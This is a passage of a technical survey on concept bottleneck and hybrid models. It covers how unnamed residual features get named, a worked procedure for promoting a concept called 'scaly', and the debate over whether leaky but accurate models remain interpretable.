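The discovered concepts closed about three quarters of the gap to the linear classifier on fruit, but only about a fifth on birds. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot easily express the small differences between bird species, and that such datasets need a specialised bank.

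The discovered concepts include "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped separate hawthorns from peaches. A rough surface is visible in a photograph, but nectar is hard to see, so the "nectar" vector may respond to flowers around the bee. A user asked to correct "nectar" would not know what to look for.

### Naming features by their nearest words

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order by finding features before they look for words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Each feature has a strength, which is never negative, and a fixed dictionary vector. Training minimises

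squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths.

The second term makes most strengths zero for any given image. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CLIP embeddings of a large image collection, without task labels. They then compared each dictionary vector with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave the feature the name of the most similar one. (The printed formula asks for the least similar word, evidently a slip.)

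The named features then served as a concept bottleneck for four datasets. With one of the CLIP image networks, the bottleneck reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the raw embedding. On CIFAR-100 it reached 67.5%, compared with 70.3%. Since random directions can also preserve accuracy, these results are little evidence of whether the names are accurate.

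In a user study, participants saw the images that most strongly activated each feature and judged whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the feature's name fitted it. They found the autoencoder's features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and generally better named. Features less similar to the words used to name them were also less consistent, so low similarity is a useful sign that a feature may not represent a clear concept. Some consistent features were still badly named.

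In a smaller test on scene photographs with labelled attributes, Rao and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and labelled attributes, where 100 is a perfect match. Their features scored 18.3, while using CLIP directly to retrieve images for each attribute scored 22.0. The names are therefore a reasonable starting point, but they match the labels too poorly to replace them.

For a residual, the method works most directly when the residual is a linear function of CLIP embeddings, as it can be in a hybrid post-hoc model. Each feature then adds

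feature strength × (residual's class weights · dictionary vector)

to the class score, apart from reconstruction error. Suppose the toy embedding has one number for stripes and one for scales, and the residual's weights for "zebra" are (0, −3). A feature with the dictionary vector (0, 1) and a strength of 1 subtracts three points from "zebra". If its nearest word is "scaly", the builder has a candidate name and knows how much the feature matters.

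The neurons of a hybrid trained from scratch have no counterpart in CLIP's text space. Methods such as CLIP-Dissect can still name them by relating the network's responses to CLIP's representation of images and text. Rao and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name the neurons they compared against.

### Building discovered concepts into a language model

A model can also be built to keep discovered concepts separate from the rest of its residual. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model that rebuilds its internal state before each prediction as the sum of supervised concepts, concepts the model discovered by itself, and a leftover residual. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, published in February 2026, the model has about 33,000 supervised concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones.

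The part of the model that predicts the next piece of text is linear, so each word's score is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual. If supervised concepts add 2 points to a word's score, discovered concepts add 2.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the word scores 5. A developer can see which unnamed concepts contribute most and try to name those first.

But an exact contribution doesn't make a concept's name correct. A concept called "legal language" might also respond to long sentences, and the sum would still be exact. The developer's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* makes a related point about probes, which can detect information in a model without confirming that the model uses it. Steerling's linear sum shows whether the model uses a concept in the last step of the calculation. Judging the name still requires examples that weren't used to choose it.

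Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model averages higher on seven benchmarks than the older LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, despite using less training compute. If this holds up, a language model can still be useful when its representation is divided, but the comparison doesn't measure how understandable the discovered concepts are.

### A procedure, worked on "scaly"

The methods above can supply candidates for a more careful process. Suppose the toy model is 100% accurate, has only "striped" on its concept list, and has a two-neuron residual. The residual is the sum of a scale signal, (0.6, 0.8) for scaly animals and (−0.6, −0.8) for the others, and a brightness signal along (0.8, −0.6). Both signals affect both neurons, so neither neuron alone represents scales.

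1. **Rank directions by their effect on the answer.** Replace the residual's component along one direction with the component from another photograph, and measure the loss of accuracy. Along (0.6, 0.8), accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Along (0.8, −0.6), it doesn't change. Ranking by variation instead could put brightness first. If the label predictor is linear, the directions that contribute most to differences between class scores are good ones to try.
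2. **Inspect extreme cases.** Look at photographs with the highest and lowest values, separately for striped and unstriped animals. Garter snakes and crocodiles come out high, zebras and bears low. Some photographs from the middle of the range should be included too.
3. **Propose several names.** "Scaly", "reptile" and "furless" all fit these four animals. A word-matching method may suggest others.
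4. **Test the names on fresh labels.** Have someone label 200 new photographs, 50 of each animal, without seeing the model's values. Suppose the direction agrees with "scaly" on 188 of them, or 94%, when the baseline is 50%. Since the other two names would do equally well, the test also needs animals that separate them.
5. **Change the direction and watch the answer.** Moving a zebra's value from low to high should change the answer to "garter snake", and a bear's should change to "crocodile". This checks that the model uses the direction in the way the name implies.
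6. **Promote the concept and retrain.** Label "scaly" on the training photographs, add it to the concept loss, and make the residual smaller or penalise it for repeating the new concept.
7. **Remeasure completeness and side-channel use.** Use test photographs that played no part in choosing the name.

Pangolins and frogs are useful for step 4. A pangolin is a mammal with scales, and a frog has neither scales nor fur.

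| Photograph | If the direction means "scaly" | If it means "reptile" | If it means "furless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | High | High | High |
| Zebra | Low | Low | Low |
| Pangolin | High | Low | High |
| Frog | Low | Low | High |

The model never saw pangolins or frogs in training, so its values for them may be erratic. If those values match none of the columns, the builder can conclude only that the direction separates the four training animals by some mixture of cues. The builder can still add "scaly" to the concept list because it is useful for the task, but shouldn't claim that the old residual represented it.

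Fresh labels matter because trying many names makes a lucky match more likely. Suppose ten names are all unrelated to a direction, and each has an even chance of agreeing with it on any photograph. On 20 photographs, there is about a 19% chance that at least one name agrees on 15 or more. Searching through 20,000 words makes such a match much more likely.

Step 7 can show that the promotion changed the list but not the model's behaviour. The table is for a model assumed to predict both concepts perfectly.

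| Measure | Before promotion | After, but the residual still supplies scales | After, and the named concept supplies scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness, accuracy score | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| SIS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drop with a random residual | 50 points | 50 points | 0 points |
| Drop with random values for "scaly" | – | 0 points | 50 points |

Completeness rises as soon as "scaly" joins the list, because it measures how well the concepts could predict the label. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* defines SIS as the agreement between a model's predictions with and without the side channel's information, so SIS rises only if the model no longer depends on the residual. Res-CBM makes this easier by removing a residual vector whenever it adds a named one, but any remaining residual vectors can still carry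 the same information. Its separate updates resemble detached training, which does little to limit a side channel.

The process can stop when the remaining directions have little effect or no proposed name passes the test. An average can hide a direction that matters for one rare class, so the ranking should also include the largest drop for any single class.

### Where naming fails

A single direction often mixes several properties. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) shows this on artificial images of coloured shapes by measuring how well the best discovered direction matches each labelled concept. One version of an older method, ACE, had a best AUC of 0.999 for "red cube" but only 0.765 for "red", so it had evidently found the combination without finding the colour. The paper's own method, CCE, reached 1.000 for "red". CCE's directions matched the true concepts less well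 after the researchers removed some of the red examples, so rare properties are likely to be harder to recover.

Sparse autoencoders can cause this mixing themselves. In a toy embedding where stripes and scales are each 0 or 1, a garter snake is (1, 1). If all dictionary vectors have length 1, representing it with separate "striped" and "scaly" features requires a total strength of 2, while a single garter-snake feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) needs only 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours adding the garter-snake feature. The "scaly" feature would then respond only to crocodiles, and its nearest word might well be "crocodile".

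A name can also fit only a direction's strongest examples. Suppose the 20 photographs that score highest on a direction all show crocodiles with large, clear scales, but moderate scores correlate with wet surfaces. Anyone who saw only the top 20 would think "scaly" was the right name. *AnyBottle*'s C² score measures how consistent a concept's most strongly activating inputs are. A high C² is a good reason to look for a name, but it can't detect this mistake, whereas sampling inputs from the direction's whole range can.

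If the right word is missing from the candidate bank, a search for the nearest word will return a wrong one instead of nothing. Rao and colleagues found two features both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those terms to the vocabulary gave each feature the right name. Removing the bridge words changed the names to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. Setting a minimum similarity, and leaving features below it unnamed, would reject some bad matches.

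Spurious cues are harder to catch because ordinary test images usually contain them too. If every reptile in the dataset lies on sand, a direction that detects sand will match "scaly" on new photographs from the same source. The builder needs photographs of crocodiles on grass and zebras on sand, or edited images in which only the scales or only the background changes.

Saralajew and colleagues found such substitutions even for concepts with labels. With majority-vote labels, their small-patch model's highest-scoring patch lay near the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict both. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. A builder who promotes "scaly" should therefore label each photograph separately, because marking every crocodile as scaly, even one with only its eyes above water,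 would teach the model to recognise crocodiles rather than scales.

Blurring the part of a bird that a concept describes lowered the concept's probability in a CEM by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. The same test applies to a promoted concept. If blurring an animal's scales hardly changes the probability of "scaly", the model is probably using other evidence.

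Naming a spurious cue can still be useful, because a builder can then remove it. Rao and colleagues trained a bottleneck to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which each kind always appeared on its usual background. Keeping only the concepts that described birds raised test accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4% overall, and from 57.5% to 71.3% for water birds on land. Removing those concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were accurate enough to be used to separate bird concepts from background concepts, which the user study alone could not establish.

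Some information in a residual has no short name. For example, the toy residual that records only whether "striped" and "scaly" differ is high for zebras and crocodiles and low for garter snakes and bears. Someone might struggle to identify what zebras and crocodiles have in common. Sorting the photographs by "striped" first solves this case, because high values then indicate no scales among striped animals and scales among unstriped ones. The builder can then add "scaly" as a concept and retrain the model instead of naming the original direction.

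Other residuals may not divide into distinct concepts. Guide Labs argues that activations can be divided along infinitely many directions and that there is no ground truth for which division is right. A gradual difference in plumage or texture might take a paragraph to describe, and users might disagree about when it is present. A builder can illustrate it with photographs from across its range, but should leave it in the residual and count it as side-channel use.

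## Whether a leaky but accurate model is still interpretable

A hybrid model usually relies on some information that users can't read, even after its builder has named every concept that can be named. Researchers disagree about whether such a model is still interpretable. Some hold that a list of concepts misleads users if the model's answer also depends on something else. Others reply that concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model needs other information, which does little harm if the model keeps it separate from the concepts. Builders have to settle this question before deployment because their choice of model depends on it.

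### The strict view

Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model interpretable if its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to the values of meaningful concepts. In the toy task, a model that uses only a yes/no value for "striped" meets this standard, but a model with scales in its residual does not, because "striped" is compatible with two of its answers, zebra and garter snake.

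One example is a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. Its concepts include tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. Training can then encode evidence of spread in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who reads the grade can't tell what the recommendation is based on, and correcting the grade also changes the encoded evidence of spread.

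With a separate residual, the clinician could correct the grade without losing the information about spread, but still couldn't see or check that information.

Almudévar and colleagues raise a related objection about causal conclusions. If a concept's value also encodes something else, changing the value changes both, so an experimenter can't attribute the effect to the concept.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, David Debot and Giuseppe Marra argue that a side channel is uninterpretable even if it has a simple form, because nobody has trained it to match a human meaning. If someone had, it would be a concept. Suppose all five of a model's concepts are true for some input, and the side channel picks the rule "yes if all five are true". The answer is right and the rule is readable. But "yes if the first is true" and "always yes" would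 have given the same answer, and a user can't tell why the network picked one rule over the others.

Parisini and colleagues advise that a task doesn't suit a concept-based approach if the true concepts don't predict the label well, even with a flexible predictor, and no more labelled concepts are available. Debot and Marra instead let the builder decide how much accuracy to trade for independence from the side channel.

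### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. He argues that most concept lists are incomplete and that few people will give up much accuracy for interpretability, so an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere other than its named concepts. He doesn't claim that leakage is always harmless.

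He compares this with research on language models, where developers use sparse autoencoders to find readable features. Researchers in that field assume that a model contains more than the features anyone has named, and they try to confine each concept to a known place instead of removing everything else.

Researchers who take the strict view accept much of this. Almudévar and colleagues also expect most concept lists to be incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the extra accuracy is worth having and whether the extra information can be made harmless.

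### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes, and Rᵢ, the rest. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)
- **Localization:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ) for every concept i

R stands for all the Rᵢ together, C₋ᵢ for the labels of every concept except i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of those concepts. In a hybrid CBM, the concepts share one residual.

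Sufficiency means that the residual supplies all the information the concept labels lack about the class. Localization compares what a concept C̄ᵢ adds inside the model with what its label adds in the data. If the model stores a second copy of the concept elsewhere, C̄ᵢ adds little to the rest of the model, and less than the label adds in the data.

In the toy task, the right-hand side of both conditions is 1 bit. The table gives the left-hand sides for models that never misread an attribute.

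| Representation | Sufficiency | Localization | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped", with scales in the residual | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| "Striped", with the whole animal in the residual | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| "Striped", with nothing useful in the residual | 0 bits | 1 bit | No |
| "Striped", with a residual that records whether the two attributes differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| One leaky value for "striped" | 0 bits | 2 bits | No |

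The leaky value fails because a correction overwrites the whole number and leaves no residual. The second row fails because the residual repeats a named concept. Both sides of the dispute object to residuals that do this, so they disagree only about information that no concept covers.

The definition doesn't mention the label predictor, so it can't guarantee that a model responds to corrections. In the toy task, a model can be accurate and respond to corrections even when localization is 0, if the residual carries the whole animal and the label predictor still takes stripes from the named concept. This is a counterexample to Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive.

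Another problem is that the residual in the fourth row meets both conditions, even though it is the code that turned a corrected zebra into a garter snake in an earlier example. If the model misreads stripes on 10% of photographs, its sufficiency falls to about 0.53 bits, which reveals the fault. But at the same error rate, the harmless scales-only residual has a localization of just 0.53 bits, only because the model's value for "striped" is sometimes wrong. A builder would therefore have to allow for ordinary concept mistakes when reading either number.

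Localization is also hard to measure. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks estimating it directly is probably intractable for large representations, and expects the fully corrected task loss to produce localization as a by-product. However, his proof for that loss assumes localization. Parisini and colleagues found some evidence against his expectation in concept embedding models, whose vectors contained more information about other concepts when training put more weight on the concept labels and used more random corrections. This makes localization less likely, even though these models respond well to corrections.

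### What shared weights can show

Espinosa Zarlenga's most direct evidence on interpretability comes from comparing the weights of two models. One is the hybrid with 22 bird concepts, 500 unnamed dimensions and the fully corrected loss. The other is an independently trained scalar bottleneck with the same concepts, which hardly leaks. Both have linear label predictors, so each species has 522 weights in the hybrid and 22 in the scalar model. For each species, he counted how many of the hybrid's top five weights were also in the scalar model's top five.

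| Model compared with the scalar bottleneck | Average overlap in the top five |
|---|---|
| The same scalar design with a different random seed | 4.45 ± 0.75 |
| Hybrid with the added loss | 4.31 ± 0.86 |
| Hybrid without the added loss | 2.01 ± 0.21 |

The scalar model has only named concepts, so at least 4.31 of the hybrid's top five weights belong to named concepts on average. Five concepts drawn at random from the 22 would include only about 1.1 of the scalar model's top five on average. The added loss clearly changes which inputs get the largest weights. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who consider the scalar model interpretable shouldn't say the same of the hybrid.

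One difference is that the scalar model's only inputs are concepts, whereas the hybrid also has 500 unnamed neurons. Suppose a species gives five concepts a weight of 1 each and the 500 neurons a weight of 0.05 each. The top five weights all belong to concepts, but the weights add up to 5 for those concepts and 25 for the neurons. If the neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √500 ≈ 1.12. If each of the five concepts is independently present half the time, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5 ≈ 1.12. The neurons would then influence the score as much as the five concepts do, and more if they tended to rise and fall together.

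The size of a weight can also be a misleading measure of influence, because concept values stay between 0 and 1 while the unnamed values have no limits. An unnamed value that ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 0.1 can move a score by 2 points, twice as much as a concept with a weight of 1.

The hybrid is almost 26 points more accurate, which also suggests that the unnamed dimensions matter a great deal. The two models must give different answers on at least a quarter of the photographs, however similar their top weights are.

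An appendix repeats the comparison for other numbers of top weights. The overlap stays close to that between two scalar models until the test includes so many weights that a random selection would do as well. The original result therefore wasn't due to choosing five. But the appendix doesn't add up the small weights, remove the residual or report an SIS, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on its side channel.

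Debot and Marra added up the weights a linear hybrid uses to predict "young" on CelebA. Their penalty moved much of the total weight from the unnamed neurons to the concepts. For Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, an SIS would be more informative than summed weights because it also accounts for the size of the unnamed values.

### Whether the objection can be tested

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most interpretability objections to leakage are unfalsifiable, because the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. This is a fair criticism of broad claims that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable". But an objection based on a stated definition can be falsified, and several definitions now exist.

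*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer into the user's terms gives the same result as translating its input into those terms and having the user work out the answer. If the results match for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable.

Suppose "striped" is the user's only term in the toy task. A user who is told how the strict model works can predict all its answers, for example "zebra" for every striped animal and "bear" for every other. The same user can predict a fully accurate hybrid's answers on only half of the photographs. Leakage therefore lowers interpretability by this definition, at least for this user. Nobody can check every possible input, since even 100 black-or-white pixels have about 10³⁰ combinations, but a sample of photographs would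 give an estimate of how often the user's predictions match the model's answers.

Parisini and colleagues also tested their leakage scores by training scalar models on eight datasets and measuring how far each model's accuracy, with every concept corrected, fell short of what the true concepts allow. This shortfall tended to be larger in models with higher concepts-task leakage scores. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant on every dataset.

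On artificial data, two models each predicted the concepts with over 99% accuracy and the label with about 99%. When every concept was corrected, one model reached the best accuracy that the concepts allow, and the other fell 30 points short. Ordinary metrics can miss this kind of difference, so if a hybrid predicts concepts about as accurately as a non-leaky model, that is weak evidence that it uses them in the same way.

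These correlations come from models without a side channel, so they don't settle the dispute about hybrids. Parisini and colleagues also report that concept embedding models with more leakage may respond better to corrections. They conclude that a model can leak even if it responds well to corrections, though a poor response does prove leakage.

One possible reason is alignment leakage. Random corrections during training always select the vector that matches the true label, so the model can learn to put more information about the class into that vector than into the other. A later correction then helps partly because it selects the vector that holds more class information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, a rising intervention curve is weaker evidence that the model uses the concept's meaning.

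The strict view is testable, and parts of it have passed. Whether people understand leaky models less well in practice remains untested. The leakage scores, SIS and the weight comparison measure properties of the model rather than the judgement of a person using it.

### Partial explanations

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their own decisions only in part. He adds that when concepts are missing, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions, so it loses accuracy without explaining any more than a leaky one.

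This confuses two questions an explanation can answer, why the animal is a zebra and why the model answered "zebra". "Striped" only partly explains why the animal is a zebra, whichever model gives the answer. But it completely explains why a strict model with yes/no concepts answered "zebra", even when the animal is really a garter snake. If X is the input, Ŷ the model's answer and Ĉ the concept values it uses, I(Ŷ;X|Ĉ) is 0 for the strict model and 1 bit for an accurate hybrid. The strict model's concepts therefore do explain its answers better, although those answers are less accurate.

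A partial explanation can still be useful if users know that it is partial. Showing only "zebra, because striped" suggests that stripes alone determined the answer. A more honest explanation would add that unnamed information ruled out "garter snake". A developer can provide this by running the model with and without its side channel and showing both answers. However, if the side channel always overrides the concepts, even a partial explanation is wrong, because the listed concepts had no effect on the answer.

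### Shortcuts and fairness

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern and can make models unfair or violate privacy. But he argues that any neural network can learn shortcuts, so researchers should study them separately from leakage.

Removing leakage wouldn't remove all shortcuts. A concept encoder could learn to treat grass as a sign of stripes, and a named concept such as an applicant's postcode could stand in for ethnicity. But with a strict bottleneck, the answer depends only on a list of concepts that someone can inspect. A residual removes that restriction, which makes shortcuts harder to control.

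Leakage can meet both conditions for being benign even when the model shouldn't use the extra information, because the conditions only cover where that information is stored and how much of it there is. Suppose every scaly animal in the training photographs stands on sand and every other animal on grass. A residual that records only the ground then has a sufficiency of 1 bit and a localization of 1 bit, so its leakage counts as benign, and the fully corrected loss rewards it exactly as much as a residual that records scales. But the model later classifies a zebra on sand as a garter snake. Similarly, a loan model's residual could encode ethnicity and still count as benign if ethnicity helped to predict past decisions.

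Leakage is also a security risk. Parisini and colleagues cite recent work showing that it can make backdoor attacks easier. In these attacks, an attacker uses a hidden trigger to influence a model's predictions.

### Which uses favour which view

The defence is most convincing for users who correct a model's concepts while it is running. They mainly want the final answer to be right, and a hybrid that responds to corrections can give them more right answers than a strict model with the same list of concepts. The builder should first run the correction tests described earlier and warn users that they can't repair a residual corrupted by an unfamiliar input.

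Auditing favours the strict view. An auditor who must show that a decision didn't depend on a protected characteristic needs to know everything that could have influenced it. Weights on named concepts don't show this if 500 other inputs also affect the decision. For audits, a builder should use a model without a side channel or deploy the hybrid only in bottleneck mode. In both cases, the builder should also make sure that the concept values don't leak. If accuracy is then too low, the advice of Parisini and colleagues applies, and the available concepts aren't good enough for the task.

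Whether a strict model or a hybrid is better for someone who wants to learn from it depends on the question. Suppose the toy model has to predict whether an animal is cold-blooded, which depends only on scales, and 80% of striped animals are scaly compared with 20% of the others. A strict model with only "striped" on its list learns that stripes indicate cold blood. This fairly summarizes how well stripes predict the label in these photographs, and the model's reasoning is fully visible. A hybrid with scales in its residual can give "striped" a weight of zero, which correctly indicates that stripes add nothing once scales are known. But the weight could also be zero because the residual contains a copy of "striped" that the model uses instead, so the user would have to measure how much the residual overlaps with the concept before drawing any conclusion from the weight.
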